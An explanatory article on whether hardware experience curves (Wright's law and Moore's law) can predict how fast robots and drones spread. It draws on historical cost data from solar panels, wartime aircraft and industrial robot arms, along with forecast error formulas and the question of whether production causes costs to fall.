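# Hardware cost curves as a predictor of how fast embodied AI spreads

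## What is a hardware cost curve, and why might it predict the spread of robots?

A hardware cost curve shows how the cost of making a machine changes as manufacturers make more of it. The unit cost of aircraft, solar panels, microchips and many other goods has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubled. Analysts often extend this pattern forward to estimate future prices. Some also infer that once robots and drones are cheap enough, they will be numerous and widely owned. The cost calculation is simple and supported by ninety years of data, but predicting how widely the machines will spread requires assumptions that a cost curve doesn't include.

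### Embodied AI and the parts of a robot

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) lists self-driving vehicles, mobile warehouse robots, robotic arms that adapt to varying factory tasks, drones that inspect infrastructure, and assistive robots in health care. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) adds robot dogs and humanoid robots. A humanoid has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some counts include models on wheels, and its shape suits workplaces and tools designed for people. *Physical AI* (2026) also counts agents that exist only in simulation, but those have no hardware to get cheaper. Drones are a borderline case because they can carry very little AI or a good deal. This is true of both FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot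 steers by watching the picture from the drone's camera, and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets.

A robot needs sensors, such as cameras or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. It also needs a computer to interpret the sensor data and choose actions, actuators to move the joints, a battery and a frame. Each actuator usually combines a motor, a gearbox or screw, a position sensor and a controller. Engineers call the list of these parts and their costs the bill of materials. It excludes assembly labour, testing and software development. The parts differ considerably in cost and in how fast they are getting cheaper. Their quality also matters, because the body limits what the software can do. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) counts the limits of the actuators among the constraints on a machine's intelligence.

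### The formula

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to its cumulative production, meaning all the units made up to a given date and not the number made per year. The usual form is

cost = a × (cumulative units)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling the cumulative units multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The percentage saved per doubling is the learning rate:

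learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Older work often gives the progress ratio instead, which is the fraction of cost that remains, so a progress ratio of 80% is a learning rate of 20%. Wright's law is the hypothesis that real products follow this formula.

Suppose the thousandth unit of some robot costs $100,000 to make, and the learning rate is 20% (b is then about 0.32). The two-thousandth unit costs $80,000 and the four-thousandth $64,000. After ten doublings, the cost has fallen to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original, which is $10,700. By then the industry has made about a million robots, because ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024. The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Over the same ten doublings, the cost falls only to 35% of the original at a 10% learning rate, but to below 3% at a 30% rate.

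Solar panels are the standard real example. The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) fitted the formula to world prices from 1976 to 1992 and found a learning rate of 18%. On that curve, the price per watt fell from $32 at one megawatt of cumulative sales to $5.90 at 340 megawatts. Early doublings require fewer sales. Going from one megawatt to two lowered the price by the same percentage as going from 100 to 200.

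Not all products get cheaper that fast. The IEA reproduces a survey of 108 cases from manufacturing firms in which the average learning rate was also 18%, but individual results ranged from costs falling about 45% per doubling of production to costs rising 7 or 8%. The learning rate for Danish wind turbines was only 4% between 1982 and 1997. The IEA notes that turbines rely on components that had already matured in other industries, and so many of a mature component have already been made that another doubling takes decades. Robot costs may also fall slowly for this reason, since some robot parts already sell in volume for other uses. If mature parts with flat costs made up 60% of a robot's cost, and the cost of the rest fell 20% per doubling, the robot would still cost 64% of the original amount after ten doublings, compared with 11% if the cost of every part fell at that rate.

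The formula does not include time, so predicting when robots will fall to a given cost also requires an assumption about how fast production will grow. A rival hypothesis, called Moore's law after the trend in microchips, is that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that the two are indistinguishable when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. With growth of 40% a year and a learning rate of 20%, for instance, Wright's law gives a cost decline of about 10% every year, the same constant decline that Moore's law would describe. Their predictions differ when production surges or stalls. Researchers have also tested how well each one forecasts real prices.

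A cost curve also depends on whose production is counted. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) argue in *The structure of technological learning* that trade barriers could put Chinese and Western makers of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, on separate curves, with each group learning only from its own output. If a market splits into equal halves, each half is one doubling behind where the whole would have been, so at a learning rate of 20% its costs are 25% higher.

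### Why costs fall with output

The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published the founding study in 1936. As Kazuhiro Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* (1999), Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence and found that the points formed a straight line on logarithmic scales. The data were thin, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the labour needed for the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3). This is a learning rate of about 21%, meaning that the labour needed per airframe fell by about 21% each time N doubled.

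*Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), associates Wright with a curve for the average cost of all units so far, though some people read him as describing the cost of the latest unit. In the GAO's example, the first ten units average $100 and the first twenty average $90, so units eleven to twenty average $80. The slope is nearly the same under both readings, but a forecaster who confuses them will get the cost level wrong.

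Wright attributed the decline partly to workers becoming more proficient and to fewer design changes interrupting them. The time spent setting up machines was also spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Purchasing also lowered costs. Wright found that the costs of labour, purchased materials and raw materials each followed a separate straight line with its own slope. A robot maker that orders motors by the hundred thousand can expect a better price than one that orders fifty.

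Redesign may matter more than any of these. The IEA cites an analysis of Japanese solar cells from 1976 to 1990 that attributes more than 70% of the cost reduction directly to a growing stock of technical knowledge. This fits the theory of "learning by doing" that the economist Kenneth Arrow established in economics in 1962 with *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Arrow argued that people learn by solving new problems, which production keeps supplying, and that they learn little from repetition alone. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow dismissed trend projections as "basically a confession of ignorance" and wanted a cause that a government could act on.

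In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group extended the idea from labour to every cost of a product and called the result the "experience curve". Its founder, Bruce Henderson, wrote that each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour hours by 10 to 15% (*The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*) and total costs by 20 to 30% after inflation (*The Experience Curve Reviewed*, 1974). Henderson conceded that nobody had adequately explained why this happens. He also observed that costs do not fall as expected when a firm holds back investment, which suggests that making more units is not enough to lower them.

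Costs may fall because an industry accumulates experience or because its factories get bigger. In a growing industry both increase together, so the data can rarely separate their effects. The difference matters a lot for a long-range forecast, because the gains from a bigger plant eventually run out, while the IEA finds that experience effects hold steady over many orders of magnitude. Mishina examined Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, where labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The plant then cut output to make room for a newer bomber, and by December labour per airframe had risen to 21,357 hours even though cumulative production had kept growing, which suggests that scale was responsible. Ford's M-20 armoured car suggests that experience was, since labour per vehicle kept falling after monthly output had dropped well below its peak.

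The Ford case comes from *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), which uses the Second World War to separate the effect of production on cost from the effect of cost on production. Ordinary market data mix the two, because low prices raise demand and therefore production, so a curve fitted to such data can show "learning" where there is none. During the war, military need determined demand regardless of price, and production rose and then fell. Using data on labour, unit costs and contract prices, including cost changes for more than 500 military products, Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the average decline in cost to experience and half to a general trend over time, though the split varied widely between products. This is probably the best evidence that production lowers costs, but it also implies that a standard curve may overstate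 the effect of production by up to a factor of two.

### Cost, price and performance

Unit cost is what the maker spends on one unit, price is what the buyer pays, and the margin is the difference. Outsiders seldom see a company's costs, so most published experience curves plot prices. Prices are a good stand-in for costs while the margin stays a fixed share of the price, but with new products it often doesn't. The IEA sets out a typical cycle described by the Boston Consulting Group. At first the maker sells below cost to create a market. Once costs drop below the price, the market leader keeps the price high, and this "price umbrella" lets new rivals compete even though their costs are still higher. Eventually the rivals force a shakeout, in which prices fall much faster than costs. After that, prices and costs decline in parallel.

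Brazilian ethanol went through most of this cycle. Its price fell 10% per doubling of production until 1986, 53% per doubling during the shakeout from 1987 to 1990, and about 22% after that. A curve fitted only to the shakeout years would have greatly overestimated later price declines. A sudden halving of a robot's price could mislead in the same way, since the maker may be accepting a lower margin or using investors' money to cover the cut.

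A performance-adjusted price divides the price by some measure of what the machine can do, as dollars per watt does for solar panels. While labour hours per B-17 airframe fell by 89%, the price the government paid Boeing fell by only 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824, because materials accounted for more of the total cost than labour did. The performance-adjusted price fell by more than 40%, because the last aircraft was much better than the first. Robots have no agreed unit of performance like the watt. If a new model costs half as much but breaks down twice as often, its buyers may be no better off.

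### The chain from production to spread

Predicting the widespread use of autonomous machines from an experience curve takes five steps, and each can fail.

1. **More production lowers unit cost.** Costs can stall or even rise, as they have for [nuclear reactors](#), when the makers stop learning or mature parts dominate the bill.
2. **Lower cost lowers price.** A maker with few rivals can keep the savings as margin, and trade barriers can keep the cheaper product away from the buyer.
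3. **A lower price lowers the cost of a task.** The purchase price may be only a small part of the cost per hour of useful work, meaning all the costs of running a robot divided by the hours of human-equivalent work it delivers.
4. **A cheaper task brings adoption.** Customers may still hold back because the machine is unreliable, the law forbids it, or using it would mean rebuilding the workplace.
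5. **Wide sale puts the machine within anyone's reach.** A non-state armed group, such as an insurgency, militia or cartel, may be able to buy a machine and still lack the skills, spare parts or software to use it.

There are real examples of the early breaks. Atouife and Jenkins note that nuclear reactor costs have risen over time worldwide, although South Korea seems to have lowered its own costs somewhat with experience. Protectionism separated Japanese solar panel prices from the global average after 2010, so *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) leaves Japan out of its forecast of panel costs.

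How a machine's price affects the cost of a task gets less attention, and the power industry shows that the cost can fall faster or slower than the price. After 1991 the price of efficient gas-fired power plants fell by 26% per doubling, according to the IEA. But the plant accounts for only 20 to 25% of the cost of its electricity, and in the European Union that cost fell by just 4% per doubling between 1980 and 1995, with fuel prices held constant. If hardware made up a quarter of a robot's hourly cost, the 89% fall in the worked example would cut the cost of an hour's work by only 22%.

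In wind power, by contrast, Danish turbines got 4% cheaper per doubling while the cost of wind electricity in the European Union fell by 18%, because operators were learning where to put turbines, how to fit them to the site and how to maintain them. Better software and more practised operators could similarly lower the cost of a robot's task while the hardware price barely moves. A forecast based on hardware alone would then underestimate how fast robots spread.

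## How accurate have cost-curve forecasts been?

Researchers have tested the first of the five steps from rising production to widespread robots more thoroughly than the others. Cost curves predict the costs of many products fairly well over five or ten years, and forecasters can calculate the likely size of the error in advance. But the tests assume that the forecaster knows how many units the industry will make, which anyone forecasting robot numbers would have to predict.

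### Testing forecasts against the past

The most detailed test, a 2017 study by Lafond and colleagues, covers 51 products. Most are bulk chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde, and the rest include energy technologies, computer hardware, televisions, beer and milk.

Forecasters usually draw a straight line through the logarithms of cost and cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues instead model the changes from one year to the next:

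change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

Here b is the exponent of the experience curve, and a small change in a logarithm is nearly the same as a percentage change. The two methods treat shocks differently. If a shortage raises a product's cost by 20%, the straight line implies that the cost will soon fall back to the line. In the model of yearly changes, the 20% increase remains and later shocks add to it, so the cost can end up far from the original curve. Lafond and colleagues chose this model partly because a standard statistical test indicated that the straight-line fit might be spurious for about half of the products.

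They then used hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from a date in the past. For each product, they estimated b from six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes, and used it to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared each forecast with the actual cost, then moved the six-year window forward a year at a time until the data ran out. Costs are far more volatile for memory chips than for milk, so before pooling the errors they divided each one by the size the model implies for that product. Finally, they ran the same procedure on simulated products generated from the model and checked whether the real errors looked different.

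The real errors were about as large as the simulated ones. Cost-curve forecasts often miss, but forecasters can work out in advance by how much, which is the best argument for using cost curves.

The sample makes cost-curve forecasts look more accurate than they are, though. Lafond and colleagues started with 53 technologies that had improved at a statistically significant rate, then dropped two because of problems with the production data. They took the data from published studies of experience curves, and they warn of a "strong sample bias". The sample leaves out products that never got cheaper, and no one can yet know whether a new kind of robot will be one of them.

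### Why Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie

Lafond and colleagues made the same forecasts with Moore's law, which needs only past costs. They gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, but even with this advantage it was only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law gave too high a cost, the other usually did too.

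The near-tie arises because the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows steadily. In the equation above, a steady logarithmic growth rate r gives, leaving out the noise,

yearly change in log cost = −b × r

If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law predicts that prices fall by the same percentage every year, as in Moore's law. The predicted logarithmic rate of decline is the Wright's law exponent multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative production. Solar panels, the usual model for forecasts of robot prices, fit this closely. Their exponent was 0.380 and their production growth rate was 0.318, which gives a predicted rate of decline of 0.121. The average rate calculated from prices alone was also 0.121, or a little over 11% a year.

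Cumulative production grows almost steadily even when annual production fluctuates, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. For formaldehyde, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 8 percentage points for annual output and half a point for cumulative output.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had already found the two laws about equally accurate on a very similar dataset. They also found that information technologies follow the same form of curve as other products, only faster. But Alberth (2008) found experience curves far better than a time trend, while Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, which they measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The most recent study, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, treats the choice between the laws as an open question.

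The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law hardly matters if robot production keeps growing at its past rate. It matters a great deal to the argument that a wave of orders will make robots cheaper sooner than the trend implies. Wright's law supports that argument because it ties cost to cumulative production, whereas Moore's law ties cost only to time. Hindcasts can't show which law is right as long as cumulative production in the data grows so smoothly.

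### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), used a formula for the expected error of a Moore's law forecast. Lafond and colleagues show that it also holds for Wright's law when cumulative production grows steadily:

variance of the error in log cost = s² × (t + t²/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term, t, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in estimating the trend. An estimate from m noisy changes has a variance of s²/m, and extending the trend for t years multiplies that variance by t².

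Suppose s is 0.1, meaning that cost typically strays about 10% from its trend in a year, and the forecaster has five yearly changes and looks five years ahead. The variance is 0.01 × (5 + 5) = 0.1, and its square root is 0.316. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that in either direction, or 0.62 in logarithms, which is a factor of about 1.9. A forecast of $10,000 for a robot therefore has a 95% range of about $5,400 to $18,600. If the trend price fell 10% a year, the expected price after five years would be 59% of today's, but the top of the range would still be above today's price, so the forecaster couldn't rule out that the price won't fall at all.

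The range grows quickly with the horizon, and more data helps most with distant forecasts. With s at 0.1, the 95% range is the forecast multiplied or divided by these factors:

| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Most real forecasts need a wider range than this. The formula treats each year's noise as independent, but a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Lafond and colleagues estimated an average autocorrelation parameter of 0.19, which widens the five-year range from a factor of 1.9 to about 2.0, and some of their alternative methods gave a value nearer 0.4. The forecaster also has to estimate s. With only five changes to estimate it from, the appropriate distribution has fatter tails, which raises the factor to roughly 2.4 even without autocorrelation. The noise also varies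 widely between products, from about 0.02 for carbon black to 0.15 for solar panels and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips.

Wright's law is also less reliable when production speeds up, because the second term of the formula grows with the square of the ratio of future to past growth in cumulative production. If cumulative production grows twice as fast as it did in the years the data cover, that term quadruples, and the factor in the example rises from 1.9 to about 2.7. Forecasts of a robot boom usually assume such an acceleration.

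Simple statistical forecasts have beaten more elaborate models in renewable energy, the field where researchers have followed them longest. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of these forecasts. Integrated assessment models, the large simulations of economy and climate behind many climate scenarios, substantially overestimated those costs. About 85% of their scenarios still put the investment cost of solar power in 2040 above the statistical forecast, mostly because they start from outdated prices.

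### Why some costs fall faster than others

The error formula assumes that each product has one fixed exponent. Exponents differ greatly between products, so a forecaster who borrows one from another industry can make large errors. The estimates of Lafond and colleagues correspond to learning rates of about 5% for wind turbines, 13% for primary aluminium, 23% for solar panels, 38% for DRAM and 44% for transistors. For milk the figure is 83%, because the performance measure used in place of cost improved by 2% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 1%. That figure is meaningless as a learning rate, since dairy farming clearly improved for reasons other than cumulative production.

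Design complexity is one explanation for why some technologies' costs fall more slowly than others'. McNerney and colleagues proposed in 2011 that engineers improve a product by trial and error, one part at a time, but changing one part often means changing others. If a lighter motor also needs a new gearbox and a new controller, the three changes together have to be an improvement, which happens less often than improving a single part. In their model, the more parts depend on each other, the more slowly cost falls. The Environmental Defense Fund, summarising research from Jessika Trancik's laboratory, likewise suggests that simple designs may advance fastest.

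Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, use complexity and the need for customisation to explain why the costs of 12 low-carbon technologies fell at different rates. A solar panel works unchanged in Spain or Chile, but engineers have to adapt a geothermal plant to its site, and what they learn at one site may be of little use at the next. Complex technologies are also very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, according to the summary from IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, so refining them takes a long time.

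Size may matter too. Wilson (2023), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, reports that small, modular products have higher learning rates and spread faster than large, indivisible ones. All robots are small compared with a power station, but a humanoid has many joints that must work together and may need fitting to each workplace, while a basic drone is simple and much the same everywhere. On these theories, drones should get cheaper faster than humanoids. Malhotra and Schmidt concede that researchers still lack a systematic and replicable way to measure either complexity or customisation, so it is hard to predict how much faster, and the theories are more useful for explaining learning rates afterwards.

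Input prices can stop costs from falling, as they did for coal-fired electricity. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of this electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The first plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Over the next 80 years average efficiency rose more than tenfold, so each unit of electricity needed much less coal. Efficiency then levelled off at 32 to 34%. The steam cycles in use had a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and other equipment reduced that by almost a third. European and Japanese plants continued to improve, so physical limits can't fully explain the American plateau. McNerney and colleagues presume that the extra cost of building a more efficient plant in America would have exceeded the savings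 in fuel.

The cost of building coal plants fell from 1902 until 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. The price of coal went up and down for more than a century with no trend. McNerney and colleagues argue that this is normal for a traded commodity, because a predictable fall in price would offer traders an easy profit. Even if plants became cheaper to build again, electricity from coal would get cheaper only until fuel made up most of its cost. Material prices would similarly limit how cheap a machine made largely of copper, steel and magnets could become.

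Wind power seems to be approaching a cost floor. Since 1980 turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* finds no fall in the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, over almost three decades of data. Bigger turbines make cheaper electricity but are harder to install, which has probably cancelled out the savings from installers' experience. If both trends continue, wind electricity will never cost much less than $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and the cost of installing them has fallen by 12% a year, nearly as fast as the cost of the panels themselves.

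This also means that a product's learning rate can change even when those of its components don't. Suppose half of a robot's cost falls 30% with each doubling of production and the other half doesn't fall at all. The first doubling lowers the total by 15%. After five doublings, the half that gets cheaper makes up only a seventh of the total cost, so the next doubling lowers the total by only 4%. A forecast that extended the initial 15% decline over ten doublings would put the robot's cost at 20% of the original amount, when it would be 51%. The error formula doesn't account for this, which is a good reason to forecast the main components separately.

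### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Because cheap goods sell more, a fitted curve can overstate how much production lowers cost. Economists call this problem reverse causality.

A model by the economist William Nordhaus, which Lafond and colleagues use in their study of wartime production, shows how far it can mislead. Let outside progress lower cost by u a year, and let demand grow by d a year at constant prices. Let e be the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%. If the true exponent is b, a forecaster who fits an ordinary experience curve will instead find

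measured exponent = (u + b × d) / (u × e + d)

A product can appear to have a respectable learning rate even when its cost does not fall with production at all, so that b is zero. If outside progress lowers its cost by 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 2, the measured exponent is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which corresponds to a learning rate of 16%.

Wartime orders largely avoid the problem. A review board at the War Department wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Behind the roughly even split that Lafond and colleagues found between experience and a general time trend, their three sets of data give rather different pictures:

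| Data | Learning rate, ignoring the time trend | Learning rate, allowing for it | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The familiar figure of 20% per doubling, which goes back to Wright's aeroplanes, describes labour. For the full cost of a broad range of products, Lafond and colleagues could attribute only 4% per doubling to experience. The result for contract prices is shaky because the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, though the labour finding holds up under the same check. They also tried many assumptions about prewar industrial output, and only implausible ones raised the share attributed to the time trend above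 about 70%.

Robot makers might learn faster than wartime factories did. The factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while robot makers keep releasing new models. Wartime contracts also gave firms little direct reason to cut costs, because the government renegotiated prices once it knew the actual production costs. Lafond and colleagues caution that the fixed designs limit how far their results apply to other products.

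If robot production stays on trend, a cost forecast can be accurate even when experience explains only part of the past decline, because progress from other sources will presumably continue too. The forecast becomes misleading when production leaves the trend. Suppose the measured learning rate is 20% but only half of the decline is due to experience. A government that orders eight times as many robots as the trend implies would then lower their cost by about 28%, rather than the 49% predicted by attributing the whole decline to experience.

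### Forecasting production itself

In all these hindcasts, the forecaster already knew how much the industry would produce. Lafond and colleagues state this, and it was reasonable because they wanted to test the link between production and cost. But anyone predicting the number of robots has to forecast production first.

A poor production forecast adds only limited error to a cost forecast. If the learning rate is 20%, overestimating cumulative production tenfold makes the predicted cost too low by a factor of about 2. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* provides an example in its solar forecasts. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Moore's law, which does not account for the slowdown, gives a solar electricity cost of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law with more plausible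 production gives $12 to $15, a modest difference compared with the other uncertainties.

The error is larger when a forecaster works in the opposite direction, from a target price to the number of robots that manufacturers must build to reach it. At the same learning rate, halving the cost takes almost nine times the cumulative production. If the forecast of what robots will cost after a given amount of production is uncertain by a factor of 2, the production needed to reach the target price is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost 9.

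Cost and production also feed each other. In Nordhaus's model, when there is no outside progress, production grows each year by

d / (1 − b × e)

With a 20% learning rate (b of about 0.32) and underlying demand growth of 10% a year, production grows about 15% a year if the price elasticity of demand is 1, which is a fourfold increase in a decade. The increase is sixteenfold if the elasticity is 2, and nearly 150-fold if it is 2.5. The cost curve is identical in all three cases, so whether the product stays niche or becomes ubiquitous depends on how buyers respond to lower prices, which cost data don't measure.

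Some researchers forecast a technology's spread directly, without using its cost. Many technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first and then quickly before levelling off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested forecasts on them in much the same way as the cost studies. Once a technology had reached 5% of its eventual spread, their central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of 2, even decades ahead.

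*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard S-curve methods tend to underestimate a technology's final size, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is already visible. Forecasts for a technology that is still growing are also very uncertain. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread, and the version in Wagenvoort's thesis runs from 13 to 470. Solar has decades of data, whereas humanoid robots have very little and are probably still well short of 5% of their curve.

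Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against reading S-curves as laws, because careless use turns messy and contested changes into "stories of inevitability". Selective data encourages this mistake. Wagenvoort and colleagues included only technologies with a complete S-curve, so their database omits products that failed early. Forecasters can use it to estimate how fast successful technologies grow, but not whether humanoid robots will succeed.

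## Did cheaper industrial robot arms spread faster?

Industrial robot arms have the longest price record of any robot. Their prices roughly halved between 1990 and 2005 and have fallen more slowly since. Factories now install far more of them each year, but when and where factories bought them depended more on what car and electronics makers were building, and on the growth of Chinese manufacturing, than on price. The arm is also only about a third of the cost of a working installation.

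### The price record

Most of the data come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. It counts a machine as an industrial robot if it is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. That includes welding and painting arms but not conveyors or mobile warehouse robots. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, collected average prices from the IFR's annual reports, dividing each market's turnover by the number of robots delivered. The prices below are in thousands of US dollars, without adjustment for inflation:

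| Market | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 112 | 79 | 60 | 62 | 53 |
| Germany | 99 | 49 | 63 | 58 | 50 |
| South Korea | – | 28 | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| China | – | – | – | 45 | 32 |

The North American average price fell 46% in the first 15 years and only 12% in the next 14. The German average was higher in 2019 than in 2001. China's fell 38% between 2007 and 2019, though the Chinese figures are based on the IFR's own estimates of the market's value.

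The average price of robots can change even if no robot's price does, because it also depends on which robots customers choose. Many recent buyers have chosen small robots, which lowers the average. In Italy the average rose from $103,000 in 1990 to $173,000 in 2008, even though list prices there had fallen about 40% by 2005.

The market research firm Interact Analysis estimates that makers' average revenue per robot fell from $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, or about 3% a year, despite a temporary rise in 2022 when supply chains broke down (The Robot Report, *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis*, 2025). The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* suggests a somewhat higher price of about $31,000 per robot, if its market value of $16.7 billion refers to the roughly 540,000 robots installed in 2024.

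The decline in industrial robot prices may now be pausing. *机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了* (2026), an article on the robot price war in the Chinese magazine 凤凰周刊, reports that the Chinese makers Inovance and Efort raised their prices in 2026, mostly by 5 to 15%, while humanoid robots were getting much cheaper. Quality Magazine reports that Interact Analysis still expects average prices to fall, but more slowly.

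### How much quality adjustment changes the result

A robot sold in 2005 was faster and more accurate than one sold in 1990, so the IFR also built a price index that adjusts for quality. Five multinational makers gave the IFR the list prices and technical characteristics of two specified models each year. The IFR then estimated what a robot with the characteristics of a 2005 model would have cost in each earlier year.

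According to Jurkat and colleagues, the method divides a robot into three components. The control unit is weighted at 20%, and the IFR tracked its price using the US producer price of computers. Mechanical parts that improve over time, such as arms and drives, are weighted at 40%, as are parts that don't, such as casings. The IFR measured mechanical improvement by payload and reach (20% each) and accuracy and speed (30% each), and assumed that cost rises in proportion to these characteristics. If the adjustment applies only to the improving parts, a 10% increase in speed raises a robot's measured quality by about 1.2% (0.4 × 0.3 × 10%).

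With exchange rates held fixed, the price index fell from 100 in 1990 to 53.5 in 2005 without the quality adjustment, or 4% a year, and to 22.1 with it, or almost 10% a year. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 60% of the adjusted decline comes from estimated improvements in quality and the rest from lower prices.

Graetz and Michaels (2015) introduced these figures to economics in *Robots at Work*. They report that robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about four-fifths after adjusting for quality. Their figures are slightly lower than the fixed-rate index because they reflect changes in exchange rates. Jurkat and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the decline in dollar prices to those changes.

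The adjusted figure is a poor measure of what buyers gained. Computer prices fell very quickly in the 1990s, so the control unit may account for much of the adjustment despite its low weight in the index. A factory that welds car doors doesn't get ten times the value from a controller with ten times the computing power. The index also omits improvements in reliability and ease of programming, which matter a great deal to factories.

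The IFR stopped producing the index after 2005 because it took too much work and raised compliance problems. Extending the 10% decline to later years would probably be a mistake. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring robot quality*, estimated the quality of Japanese robots from 1990 to 2018 by comparing average prices with the Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted price index. They found that quality improved about three percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. They advise caution because they lacked data on individual models and their method misses new uses that better software made possible.

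### What drove installations

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which summarises the World Robotics 2026 report. The working stock reached 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The stock is an estimate because, for every country except Japan, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming each robot works for exactly 12 years.

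Over the long run, robots became cheaper and more common. Graetz and Michaels calculate that the average number of robots per million hours worked across 17 countries rose from 0.58 in 1993 to 1.48 in 2007. They attribute the increase to falling prices, but their price series varies by year and country and not by industry, so the data can't separate the effect of price from other changes over the same period. In their theoretical model, the assumptions guarantee that lower prices increase robot use.

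Graetz and Michaels show that the type of task mattered. They identified the occupations of 1980 that robots could at least partly do by 2012, and calculated each industry's share of hours in those occupations. Industries with a higher share later added many more robots, with the largest increases among makers of transport equipment, chemicals and metal. The published version, *Robots at Work* (2018), estimates that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. This is evidence that robots were worth buying, but it doesn't show how many more firms would buy if prices fell.

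Price does not seem to have been the main influence on installations, which grew at different rates in regions where robots became cheaper. *World Robotics 2024* (Müller, 2024) reports that annual installations grew from 99,000 in 2013 to 382,000 in 2023 in Asia and Australia, from 43,000 to 92,000 in Europe, and from 30,000 to 55,000 in the Americas. South Korea had the lowest average price in the table, yet its installations have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019.

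The pattern was similar in Britain in 2005, when robot sales were flat and very few small companies bought any, even though most new robots cost less than £30,000 and refurbished ones often less than £10,000, according to The Engineer's *UK businesses snub cheap robots*. American sales grew 30%, even though the average robot cost about $60,000 in North America, compared with $46,000 in Britain.

From year to year, price and sales have often moved in the same direction. Installations reached a record in 2022, when prices rose. In 2024 Interact Analysis found that the average price fell 3.6% and shipments fell 2.4%. The South China Morning Post reported that weak demand from car and renewable energy companies had started a price war among robot makers in China. Here demand was affecting price, and this reverse causality distorts experience curves.

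Much of that demand comes from a few industries. Car makers and their suppliers installed 25% of all robots in 2023, and electronics companies installed 23%. Electronics installations had just fallen 20% in a year because companies were running down stocks built up during the supply shortages. Car makers' investment cycles can make robot demand rise in one region while it falls in another. In 2005 European car makers bought 28% fewer robots, while the car industry in the Americas installed 47% more, according to American Machinist. Brazil's car industry more than tripled its installations in 2025, probably because Chinese car makers were building factories there.

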